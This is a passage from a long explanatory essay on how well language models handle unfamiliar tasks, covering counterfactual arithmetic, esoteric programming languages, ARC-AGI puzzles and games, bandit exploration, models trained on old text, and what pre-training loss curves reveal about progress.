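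In arithmetic, how common a base is seems to matter more than how close it is to base 10. All four models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10. Including up to 16 worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap between GPT-4's performance in base 10 and in other bases, but didn't close it. One would expect this of a predictor trained on text where sums are nearly always in base 10. Wu and colleagues also cite research in which larger models did worse on tasks that contradicted their training text, possibly because they relied on it more.

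Some of the changed tasks may be harder than the originals. Base 11 has an extra digit, and finding a note in a transposed melody can take two steps instead of one. People can also do badly when a goal changes. Chollet cites experiments in which people were quite good at finding short routes through a set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they did worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point next. Wu and colleagues suspect that people could do the changed tasks in their study if they had enough time. They also found that models that did well under the usual rules tended to do well under the changed ones, so at least some of the skill carried over.

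These models had all been through post-training, so their failures don't show what pre-training alone can do. Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily prevent such failures. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models trained with reinforcement learning, both far smaller than leading models. On problems whose rules contradicted what the models knew, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the model with 7 billion weights and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the one with 3 billion.

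### Programming in obscure languages

Esoteric programming languages, which people invent mostly for fun, are a harder test because nearly every rule differs from ordinary languages. Brainfuck has eight commands, each a single character. They move along a row of memory cells, add or subtract 1, read or print a character, and repeat a stretch of code. To print "K", a program has to bring a cell to 75, the code for that letter. A Befunge program is a grid of characters that the computer can read in any direction.

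Han and colleagues gave models the full rules of each language, along with example programs and explanations. The ranges in the table cover prompts with 1, 4 and 10 examples.

| Task | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brainfuck: print a two-letter word | 2–10% | 2–13% | 64–71% |
| Brainfuck: copy five characters | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Brainfuck: sort five items | 0% | 0% | 1% |
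| Befunge: print a two-letter word | 92–93% | 72–100% | 70–93% |
| Befunge: list Fibonacci numbers | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Befunge: calculate a factorial | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Copying five characters in Brainfuck takes only ten commands, a read and a print for each character. Sorting requires loops that compare cells and keep track of the current position. So o1 could apply unfamiliar rules in very short programs but could hardly write longer ones. Han and colleagues attribute the failures to next-token training on passive data, but GPT-4o also has post-training, so its failures can't be attributed to pre-training alone. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 on the Brainfuck tasks suggests that reasoning training helps a model apply new rules.

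Newer models still do badly if they have to write the program in one go. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) contains 80 problems that the best models always solve in Python. GitHub has about 685,000 projects tagged as Python, but only 2,028 tagged as Brainfuck and 11 tagged as Shakespeare, which are both esoteric programming languages. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 2 of the 80 problems in Brainfuck. The highest score in any of five esoteric languages was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge with up to five rounds of error messages. The prompt told models to output only code, and responses could not exceed 32,000 tokens, which may have held back models that reason at length.

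The same model, GPT-5.4, did far better when it could edit files and run code. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let models do both without limit and gave them three chances to submit each program. GPT-5.4 solved 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems and averaged 99.7% across four languages, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%.

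Opus and GPT-5.4 often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck instead of writing it themselves, although nothing in the prompt suggested this. On one problem, Opus first submitted 1,884 bytes of handwritten Brainfuck, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator, whose 24,500-byte output passed every test. The generator could name memory cells and reuse code, whereas a person or model editing raw Brainfuck has to keep track of all this unaided. When Sharma and colleagues banned generators, Opus solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems and GPT-5.4 solved 29.

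A written description of the strategy didn't help weaker models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 Brainfuck problems with the description, but it solved 64 when it also had a library of Python helper code taken mostly from Opus's work. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 4 problems on its own and 7 with the library, apparently because it had trouble assembling working programs even from ready-made parts.

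GPT-5.4 could therefore program in Brainfuck, despite the 2.5% score. It succeeded largely by combining its knowledge of Python with rules it could test, which turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. This is a real ability to adapt, and human programmers do much the same when they write compilers. But it depends on Python, which both pre-training and post-training cover heavily.

Tests on familiar material can hide large differences in how well models handle unfamiliar tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix problems in real Python projects, GPT-5.4 scored 78.2% and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8%. Kimi averaged 11.3% across the four esoteric programming languages.

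### ARC-AGI

Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1, to test intelligence as he defines it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input grid. For example, every input grid might contain several shapes, while every output grid contains only the largest, coloured red. The rules differ between puzzles, so memorising solutions should not help much.

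The puzzles don't require language or school knowledge. They assume only four kinds of knowledge that Chollet thinks people are born with: how objects hold together and move, the fact that some things act towards goals, small numbers, and basic geometry.

GPT-3 solved none of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024, even though developers had greatly scaled up pre-training in between. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, and 88% with much more computing power. OpenAI had included many of the public practice puzzles in o3's training, so familiarity with the format may explain part of the jump. By September 2026, ARC-AGI-1 was nearly saturated, according to *PotARCin* (2026).

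ARC-AGI-2 has more complex puzzles of the same kind. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered a contest on it, and that the best solved 24% of the hidden puzzles. Contest entries had to run within strict limits on computing power. In February 2026, Google reported a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 for Gemini 3 Deep Think, a commercial model not bound by those limits.

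The jump from GPT-4o to o3 is good evidence that something other than more pre-training made the difference. It doesn't show what a base model can do, because GPT-4o isn't one. The label "base LLMs" on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* can be misleading, since it refers to general-purpose models that answer without extended reasoning, regardless of their post-training. Reasoning models have had more reinforcement learning than GPT-4o, and they also write much more before answering. Wang and colleagues found with "Okay" that a base model can sometimes write more before answering without the additional reinforcement learning.

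Critics also question what the puzzles measure. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test built around one class of puzzle may measure skill at those puzzles instead of general intelligence. A correct grid doesn't prove that a model has learned the puzzle's rule, so *PotARCin* examines whether models can reuse the rule in closely related tasks.

Scores also leave out efficiency, which is central to Chollet's definition. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, measured by running cost. Cost is only a rough proxy, because Chollet's definition concerns how much knowledge and practice a system needs. ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, replaces the fixed puzzles with interactive environments.

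### Models that have read only old text

The cleanest way to make a concept new to a model is to train the model only on text from before the concept existed. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights, pre-trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The base version is unusually good for isolating the effect of pre-training, because books and newspapers from that period contain no chatbot conversations or reasoning traces from other models.

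Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on text from decades before Python was invented could learn the language from a few example functions in the prompt. Each model had 100 attempts at every problem in HumanEval. The models trained on old text solved far fewer problems than similar models trained on the web, though larger old-text models did slightly better than smaller ones. Every correct program the old-text models wrote was either a simple one-liner, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example.

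In the most interesting success, the prompt contained a cipher function that shifts each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and talkie wrote the function that reverses it by changing one plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model that copied the example and changed a sign more or less at random would also have a good chance of getting it right within 100 attempts.

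A model with the same design as talkie, trained with the same amount of computing power but on web text, did better on standard tests. Removing questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halved the difference, and the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and work with numbers. Poor scans probably account for some of the remaining difference. In a separate experiment, models learned only 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts as from human ones, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

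In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. On an easy set of multiple-choice science questions, the base model got 43% right. Talkie got 56%, and Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern base model, got 77%. Qwen's higher score can't be attributed to better reasoning alone, because it was also trained on much more text and the questions suit modern readers.

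Later knowledge is hard to keep out of a training set of old text. Talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany after the Second World War, probably from misdated documents or modern introductions to old books. One common check is whether a model predicts text about events after the cut-off year less well than text about earlier events. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a model trained on classical Chinese, found a similar drop in models whose training text did not stop at the cut-off year. Leaked facts like these would not teach a model Python, so they matter less for the programming test than for tests of foresight.

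Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The nearest attempt so far is a model trained on text from before 1900. According to its developer's page, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model learned to reason about observations that contradict the physics of its time, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. It did so only after extra training on physics texts, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning. People who already knew which observations mattered also supplied them to the model.

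In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that compression can't explain a discovery like general relativity, because Einstein had so little data to compress. Zahavy thinks language models can find patterns and are quickly mastering proof, but lack a way to generate new explanatory hypotheses. A supporter of compression could answer that general relativity made physics simpler by bringing gravity and motion under one theory. But the theory would barely help compress a corpus of ordinary text, so next-token training would reward a model very little for finding it.

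### New results in mathematics

In 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics. In May, as The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it.

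No training text contained these answers, so the systems can't have recalled them. The results show that current AI can produce new knowledge, at least where the question is precise and someone can check the answer. Zahavy is concerned with new starting assumptions for a science, while these results answer questions that mathematicians had already posed, so they don't refute Zahavy's position.

They also don't show which stage of training made the difference. Suppose a proof has 50 difficult steps, and a base model gets each right 80% of the time. It would complete the proof about once in 70,000 attempts. If reinforcement learning raised the success rate per step to 98%, the model would complete the proof 36% of the time. In that case the ability was already latent in the base model, and a developer with an automatic proof checker might have found the proof by running the base model enough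 times. But if the base model practically never took one of the steps, later training must have supplied something essential.

The finished proof looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a developer would have to give the base model the same problem and tools, and a similar number of attempts. Even if the base model succeeded, that would be evidence for pre-training on human text only if the model had not already learned from other models' reasoning traces.

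## Can models act well in environments they have never seen?

A maths problem includes all the information needed to solve it, but in an unfamiliar environment an agent gets most of that information only by acting. It therefore has to choose some actions just for what it can learn from them. It also has to revise its guesses when a result contradicts them, plan several moves ahead, and recover from mistakes.

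A language model acts in a loop. Software puts the current observation into the prompt, the model writes an action, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the prompt. At step t, the model picks its action from

π(aₜ | instructions, o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ)

where each o is an observation and each a an action. The weights stay the same from step to step, and only the history grows.

Suppose a game shows a blue square, a red square and a strip of grey cells, with no explanation. The agent presses the first key and the blue square moves up. It presses the second and both squares move right. It might now guess that the red square copies only sideways moves, and it can test this by pressing the key for left. Later it steers the blue square onto the grey strip and the level restarts. The agent loses some progress, but it now has reason to avoid grey.

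Recovering from mistakes matters more as tasks get longer. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps and any mistake ruins the task, it will finish a 500-step task 0.7% of the time (0.99⁵⁰⁰). If it repairs nine out of ten mistakes, it will finish 61% of the time.

### Which button pays best?

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested exploration on its own with a multi-armed bandit, a problem like the slot machines in Ortega and colleagues' example. The main version has five buttons. The best one gives 1 point 60% of the time, and the others give 1 point 40% of the time. The model usually got 100 presses, and its prompt described the task and gave the results so far.

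Always pressing the button that looks best so far is a poor strategy. Suppose a player tries each button once and then always presses the one with the highest average. The best button pays nothing on its first press 40% of the time. There is an 87% chance that at least one of the other four paid (1 − 0.6⁴), and that button's average will always stay above zero. The player then never returns to the best button, and this alone spoils 35% of games. In 48% of 1,000 simulated games, a player following this greedy rule never pressed the best button during the second half.

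Standard bandit algorithms did so in only 1% or 2% of games. One of them, called UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a bonus for uncertainty. In a common version,

score = average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number for that button. After 22 presses, a button that has averaged 0.6 over 20 of them scores 1.16, while one that has averaged 0.5 over the other two scores 2.26. UCB presses the second button because so little is known about it.

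Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a chat version of Llama 2 with up to 32 prompt designs. GPT-4 played 20 long games with the simplest prompt. In more than 60% of them, it stopped pressing the best button after the early rounds and never went back to it. In a few other setups, the model failed in the opposite way and kept pressing all the buttons about equally often.

The only setup that worked on the five-button problem gave GPT-4 a hint about the need to explore, a reminder to reason step by step, and a running table of how often each button had been pressed and its average payout. With this setup, GPT-4 played 40 games of 200 presses each, and in 3% of them it never pressed the best button in the second half. With a raw list of results instead of the table, the figure was 12%.

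Krishnamurthy and colleagues accept that the success can be seen as encouraging, since GPT-4 could explore when given a suitable prompt. But software had kept the tallies for it, and in a complicated environment nobody may know in advance what to tally. All three models had been through post-training, which evidently hadn't fixed the problem.

### The knowing-doing gap

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied why models explore so little. They gave Google's Gemma 2 models 50 presses on bandits with 10 buttons. When the models reasoned in writing, the versions with 9 and 27 billion weights tried about 65% of the buttons, and the one with 2 billion tried 40%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about a quarter. They mostly settled on a favourite button within ten presses.

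The smallest model also tended to copy the action that appeared most often in its prompt, even when its reward was low. When the researchers repeated one button many times in the prompt, the smallest model chose that button up to 96% of the time, compared with only 14% for the largest model. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this tendency comes from supervised pre-training. That seems plausible, because in ordinary text a phrase that has already occurred many times is likely to occur again.

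In one test, researchers asked the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each button's score, and then act on the result. It identified the correct button in 87% of its calculations. When its calculation was right, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. Researchers call this failure to act on a correct calculation the knowing-doing gap.

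A larger or better-informed world model wouldn't obviously help here, since the model had already calculated which action to take. Next-token training rewards a plausible calculation and a plausible choice, but it trains the model to base the choice on the calculation only to the extent that choices follow from calculations in the training text.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning, using the points they earned as the reward. The models lost fewer points through wrong choices after this training. The smallest model tried 12% more of the buttons after 30,000 updates, although the share it tried had fallen at first. When its history contained up to ten repeats of a button, it copied the most frequent choice 35% of the time, down from 70%. In noughts and crosses, its average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, and it went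 from losing nearly every game against a strong search program to drawing.

Its exploration still fell short of UCB's. Giving the model an extra point during training for each untried button it pressed raised coverage from 50% to 70%, so the reward has to encourage exploration for the model to learn it. Forcing the largest model to try every button once at the start worked even better, bringing it close to UCB without any training. These models were apparently much worse at gathering information than at using it.

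Imitation also worked. The researchers ran UCB on many bandits, recorded 32,000 games, and fine-tuned the smallest model to predict UCB's moves. The model then played about as well as UCB. UCB doesn't use any information missing from the records, so they don't contain the false evidence that misled the imitators of stock traders. But this method required someone to already know a good way to explore.

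### Improving without changing the weights

A model with fixed weights can also get better at a task as results build up in its prompt, which researchers call in-context reinforcement learning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite studies by Laskin, Lee, Raparthy and their co-authors, who trained transformers on records of other agents solving related tasks. The transformers then explored and improved in similar new tasks.

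A network trained to predict actions can learn to act well in unfamiliar environments if each training record follows an agent from its first clumsy attempts to its last skilled ones. To predict the next action well, the network has to infer how far the agent has progressed and what it would have learned from its latest results. When the network then acts for itself, it continues the record by improving on its earlier attempts.

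Another kind of training gives the network a history of presses and has it predict which button is actually best. Anyone who samples an action from its predictions is then using Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm that chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one:

p(choose a) = p(a is best | results so far)

If the network assigns button 2 a 30% chance of being the best, it presses that button 30% of the time, and less often as evidence builds up against it. Lee and colleagues showed that pre-trained transformers can carry out this algorithm.

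So a fixed network trained only to predict can learn to explore. But Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe this kind of training as laborious, expensive and possibly specific to the task. The results also depend on the training data, so they don't show what a model learns from web text, where people mostly report what worked.

### ARC-AGI-3

Bandit tasks leave out most of what makes an environment unfamiliar, because the prompt explains the buttons and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of turn-based games with no text or stated objective, so the player has to discover both how the game works and what counts as winning. The games use a 64 × 64 grid with 16 colours, and the player has up to five keys, an undo action and the ability to select a cell.

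Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random play sometimes solves it, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. The foundation ran up to a million random moves to check that nobody could pass the later levels by luck. It set up its own game studio and tried to avoid resemblance to existing games. The studio considered two of its own games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. This test uses the same idea as Sutskever's example of two files, which compress better together if they share structure.

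The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that the organisers use to test models, and 55 private ones for a competition (*Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Scores depend on the number of actions a player takes. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions among those who finished each level. Matching that median earns full marks for the level, and exceeding it divides the score by the square of the ratio between the two numbers. If the median is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets a quarter of the marks, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

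This scoring matches Chollet's definition of intelligence better than accuracy does, because a model scores lower the more experience it needs in the game. A model that scores near zero may therefore still have solved something. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each game, not that everyone solved all of them.

Frontier models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out in March 2026. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the record on the semi-private games, at 7.8%. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2% and solved five games that no model had solved before. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% in another.

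The standard setup keeps only the notes the model writes, while the other setup, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with those in Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, and in ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Standard setup | Highest listed score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
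| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With the provider adapter, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected models to need far more exploration than people even after learning to solve the games. But a run with the adapter cost roughly $340 per game, while the human testers received about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

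Astra's notes show some of how it did this. It explored, modelled and planned, in the ordinary sense of those words. It invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", a plan to lengthen and shorten coloured mechanisms in order. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a small program to find its way through a maze, added others for combat and moving guards, and used one to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

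Current AI systems seem able to act well in small, closed environments they have never seen. ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Most people finish a game within about 20 minutes, so the benchmark can't test whether an agent keeps learning for months.

### Does the skill come from pre-training?

These scores come from models that were trained further after pre-training. As with the new results in mathematics, isolating the effect of pre-training would require testing a base model on the same games with the same memory and tools. The base model would also need examples of play in its prompt, or it might write the game's next screen itself instead of waiting for the result of its move.

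Skill at static puzzles clearly isn't enough to act well in a new environment. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, at 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 2.6% on the interactive ARC-AGI-3, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 78.1% and 5.8%. Some of that gap may come from the memory setup and the harsh scoring. Still, both models can infer a rule from a few examples, so something else must limit them when they have to produce the examples themselves.

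The semi-private games are also a rough test of whether training on some environments transfers to others, since developers can't train on them directly. The leading models pass this test, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much the games differ from the environments the models were trained on. Developers could have built thousands of practice games modelled on the 25 public ones. The foundation believes that something similar happened with its earlier puzzles, "either incidentally or intentionally", because Gemini 3 used their colour code in its reasoning when the prompt hadn't mentioned it.

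Schmied and colleagues' results are a more modest sign of transfer. They drew their training bandits from a pool of 512 so that the model couldn't memorise the payouts, but every task in that pool was a bandit problem. Transformer says of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, that tricks learned in chess wouldn't automatically help with Othello or protein folding, though a general strategy for learning could.

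Models can complete increasingly long software tasks. In a November 2026 report on AI capabilities that matter for AI research, the evaluator METR gives models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year.

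No agent could finish a task like that if its errors compounded as badly as the worst-case theory of imitation allows. The agent has to notice failed tests, undo bad changes and try something else. But these agents have practised on a great deal of code with automatic feedback, and a new Python project is much less foreign to them than a game with unknown rules. A 27-hour horizon is strong evidence that agents can persist and recover from mistakes after heavy post-training, but it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar environments and very little evidence about base models.

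### Do fixed weights rule out general intelligence?

Some researchers think the real obstacle is instead that models don't learn during use. Developers freeze a model's weights after training, so nothing it does for one user changes what it can do for the next. These researchers believe general intelligence requires such learning, and that neither more pre-training nor more reinforcement learning beforehand can replace it.

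A writer for Transformer gives the example of learning to drive in Florida, which took 50 supervised hours. A language model has read far more about driving than any teenager and still can't drive. Yann LeCun wants to pair a world model with a second system that acts and learns from the consequences. David Silver, who led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research, has raised over $1 billion for a company whose models would learn from experience without imitating human data. Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, argues that a model with a fixed architecture and fixed weights can recombine what it has stored but can't produce truly new ideas.

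Cao's version is hard to reconcile with the new mathematics of 2026, unless those proofs count as recombination, in which case recombination can achieve a great deal. The driving example is also weaker evidence than it seems, because changing a system's weights doesn't by itself make it learn quickly. Waymo's self-driving system does learn from experience, but it has needed more than 200 million miles of driving, plus billions of simulated miles.

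The main reply is that a model can keep what it learns in its context or in files. ARC-AGI-3 provides good evidence for this. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories, without changing the model. The model then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official list had got past the first. François Chollet considered such settings fair because any customer can use them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out software built specially for the benchmark.

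Software of that special kind can greatly improve a model's performance without changing its weights. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95%. The researchers reran games that scored below 80, using more reasoning, and kept the better result. The reruns account for part of the 82-point gain but are very unlikely to explain most of it.

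*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard using an open model on a single graphics card. The agents recorded confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, which they could still read after their context filled up. Nobody trained the weights on the test games, though one submission switched partway through to weights from earlier reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the result to many design choices together.

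Notes can only hold what an agent can put into words. It can write "grey cells restart the level", but it would struggle to write down how a good driver judges a gap in traffic. AI researchers met much the same problem in the 1970s, when they interviewed doctors and turned their answers into rules for a program that diagnosed infections. The program lacked whatever knowledge the doctors couldn't put into words. A long context helps because the agent can keep the raw experience as well as its summary, but even the longest context eventually fills up. Mistaken notes are also a danger, since the agent rereads them at every step.

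So written memory can replace updating a model's weights for rules that fit into words and code, but probably not for everything a person learns over years on a job. How much that matters for AGI depends on how much intellectual work requires knowledge that doesn't fit into words and code, which nobody has measured well.

The argument also isn't specific to pre-training, since a model's weights are just as frozen after reinforcement learning ends. Learning from context, the ability that makes notes useful, first appeared in models trained only to predict text. The weights don't have to stay fixed, either. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the breakthrough in the foundation's 2024 contest was test-time training, in which a program adjusts a network's weights during the test. A developer could similarly train an agent on its daily records, using the ordinary next-token loss. But the padlock experiment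 by Douglas and colleagues suggests that such retraining may correct a model's expectations without making it succeed much more often.

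## How much of frontier models' progress comes from pre-training?

Anyone can experiment on a small open model, but the companies that build the most capable models rarely publish anything about their base models. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki released a history of the company's pre-training loss going back to GPT-3.5. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which includes Anthropic's own loss curve.

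Pachocki considers progress on better compressors "key to understanding the arc of advances in AI", since he thinks other methods mostly use what the compressor has learned. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be right after pre-training. But developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, so it can't reflect anything reinforcement learning adds. Measuring it afterwards wouldn't help, because post-training tends to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text, as it did with LIMA.

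### OpenAI's loss since GPT-3.5

OpenAI tested 13 models on the same sample of its internal code, which it had kept out of their training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures from Pachocki's post: GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and the first model to produce new results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

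Loss fell very unevenly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Getting from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Over that period, OpenAI's best score on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles rose from about 5% to 88%, so a lot of progress was possible with little improvement in loss.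 Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI would go from 0.76 to that range in about half a year. Predicting what those capabilities will be is much harder. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### Same loss, different abilities

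Kaplan compares OpenAI's losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's index of general capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, probably because they share a base model, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had about the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

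GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, which is 0.04 bits per token, or about 40 bits per 1,000 tokens. GPT-4o's total loss over the same 1,000 tokens is about 1,300 bits, so the reduction is only 3%, but it adds up over a long text. With a 40-bit reduction, GPT-4.5 typically gives the whole 1,000-token passage about a trillion (2⁴⁰) times the probability that GPT-4o does.

Better compression helped. GPT-4.5 scores ten points higher on the index than GPT-4o, and neither had o1's training in long written reasoning. But in this comparison, reasoning training raised the index more than better compression did.

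Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. The timing of progress across the industry also points to reinforcement learning. The research group Epoch AI found that its capability index grew almost twice as fast over two years as it had before. The speedup came roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers put more effort into reinforcement learning. For most of those two years, OpenAI's loss hardly changed.

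But Epoch AI notes that in the same few months, models also began to write reasoning before they answered, and developers spent more computing power on each answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from writing more, which a base model can sometimes do if its answer starts with a word such as "Okay". Progress didn't speed up at all on an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows only five submissions and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such restricted conditions. If so, that would be further evidence that reinforcement learning caused the speed-up elsewhere.

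Pachocki can accept all of this, because o1 might just be using more of what its base model had already learned. Loss figures can show that pre-training wasn't the only source of progress, but not whether the rest came from abilities the base model already had, because the loss would be the same whether reinforcement learning drew out a latent ability or added a new one.

### Why laboratories can't compare their losses

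Anthropic's and OpenAI's losses can't be compared directly, because each company tests on its own code and some text is easier to predict. If Anthropic reported a loss of 0.80 and OpenAI one of 0.76, OpenAI's base model would not necessarily be better. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, shows how much the loss can depend on the text. The base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro had a loss of 0.20 bits per byte on private code, 0.40 on recent research papers and 0.68 on worked solutions to maths problems.

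Loss per token also depends on how long the tokens are. Suppose two models compress a million bytes of code equally well, to 225,000 natural-log units. If one model's tokenizer splits the code into 250,000 tokens and the other's splits it into 225,000 longer ones, their losses per token are 0.90 and 1.00. Dividing by the number of bytes instead gives both models the same loss, about 0.32 bits per byte. Magic reports its results this way.

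According to oaoage, Kaplan thinks only the slopes of the two companies' curves can be compared. Even slopes depend somewhat on the tokenizer. In the example, the same improvement in compression would produce an 11% larger drop in loss for the model with longer tokens.

A change of tokenizer may even have distorted OpenAI's own curve. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for OpenAI's switch with GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has about twice the vocabulary and usually produces fewer tokens, so an uncorrected curve would understate the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. OpenAI also admits that its held-out sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

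A test on code might also exaggerate recent models' general improvement, because they train on more code. OpenAI's programmers may also have used earlier models to write some of the code in the sample, and such code would probably be easier for newer models to predict. Open models, whose losses outsiders can measure on any text, provide some evidence against the first worry.

### How much do models improve at a fixed loss?

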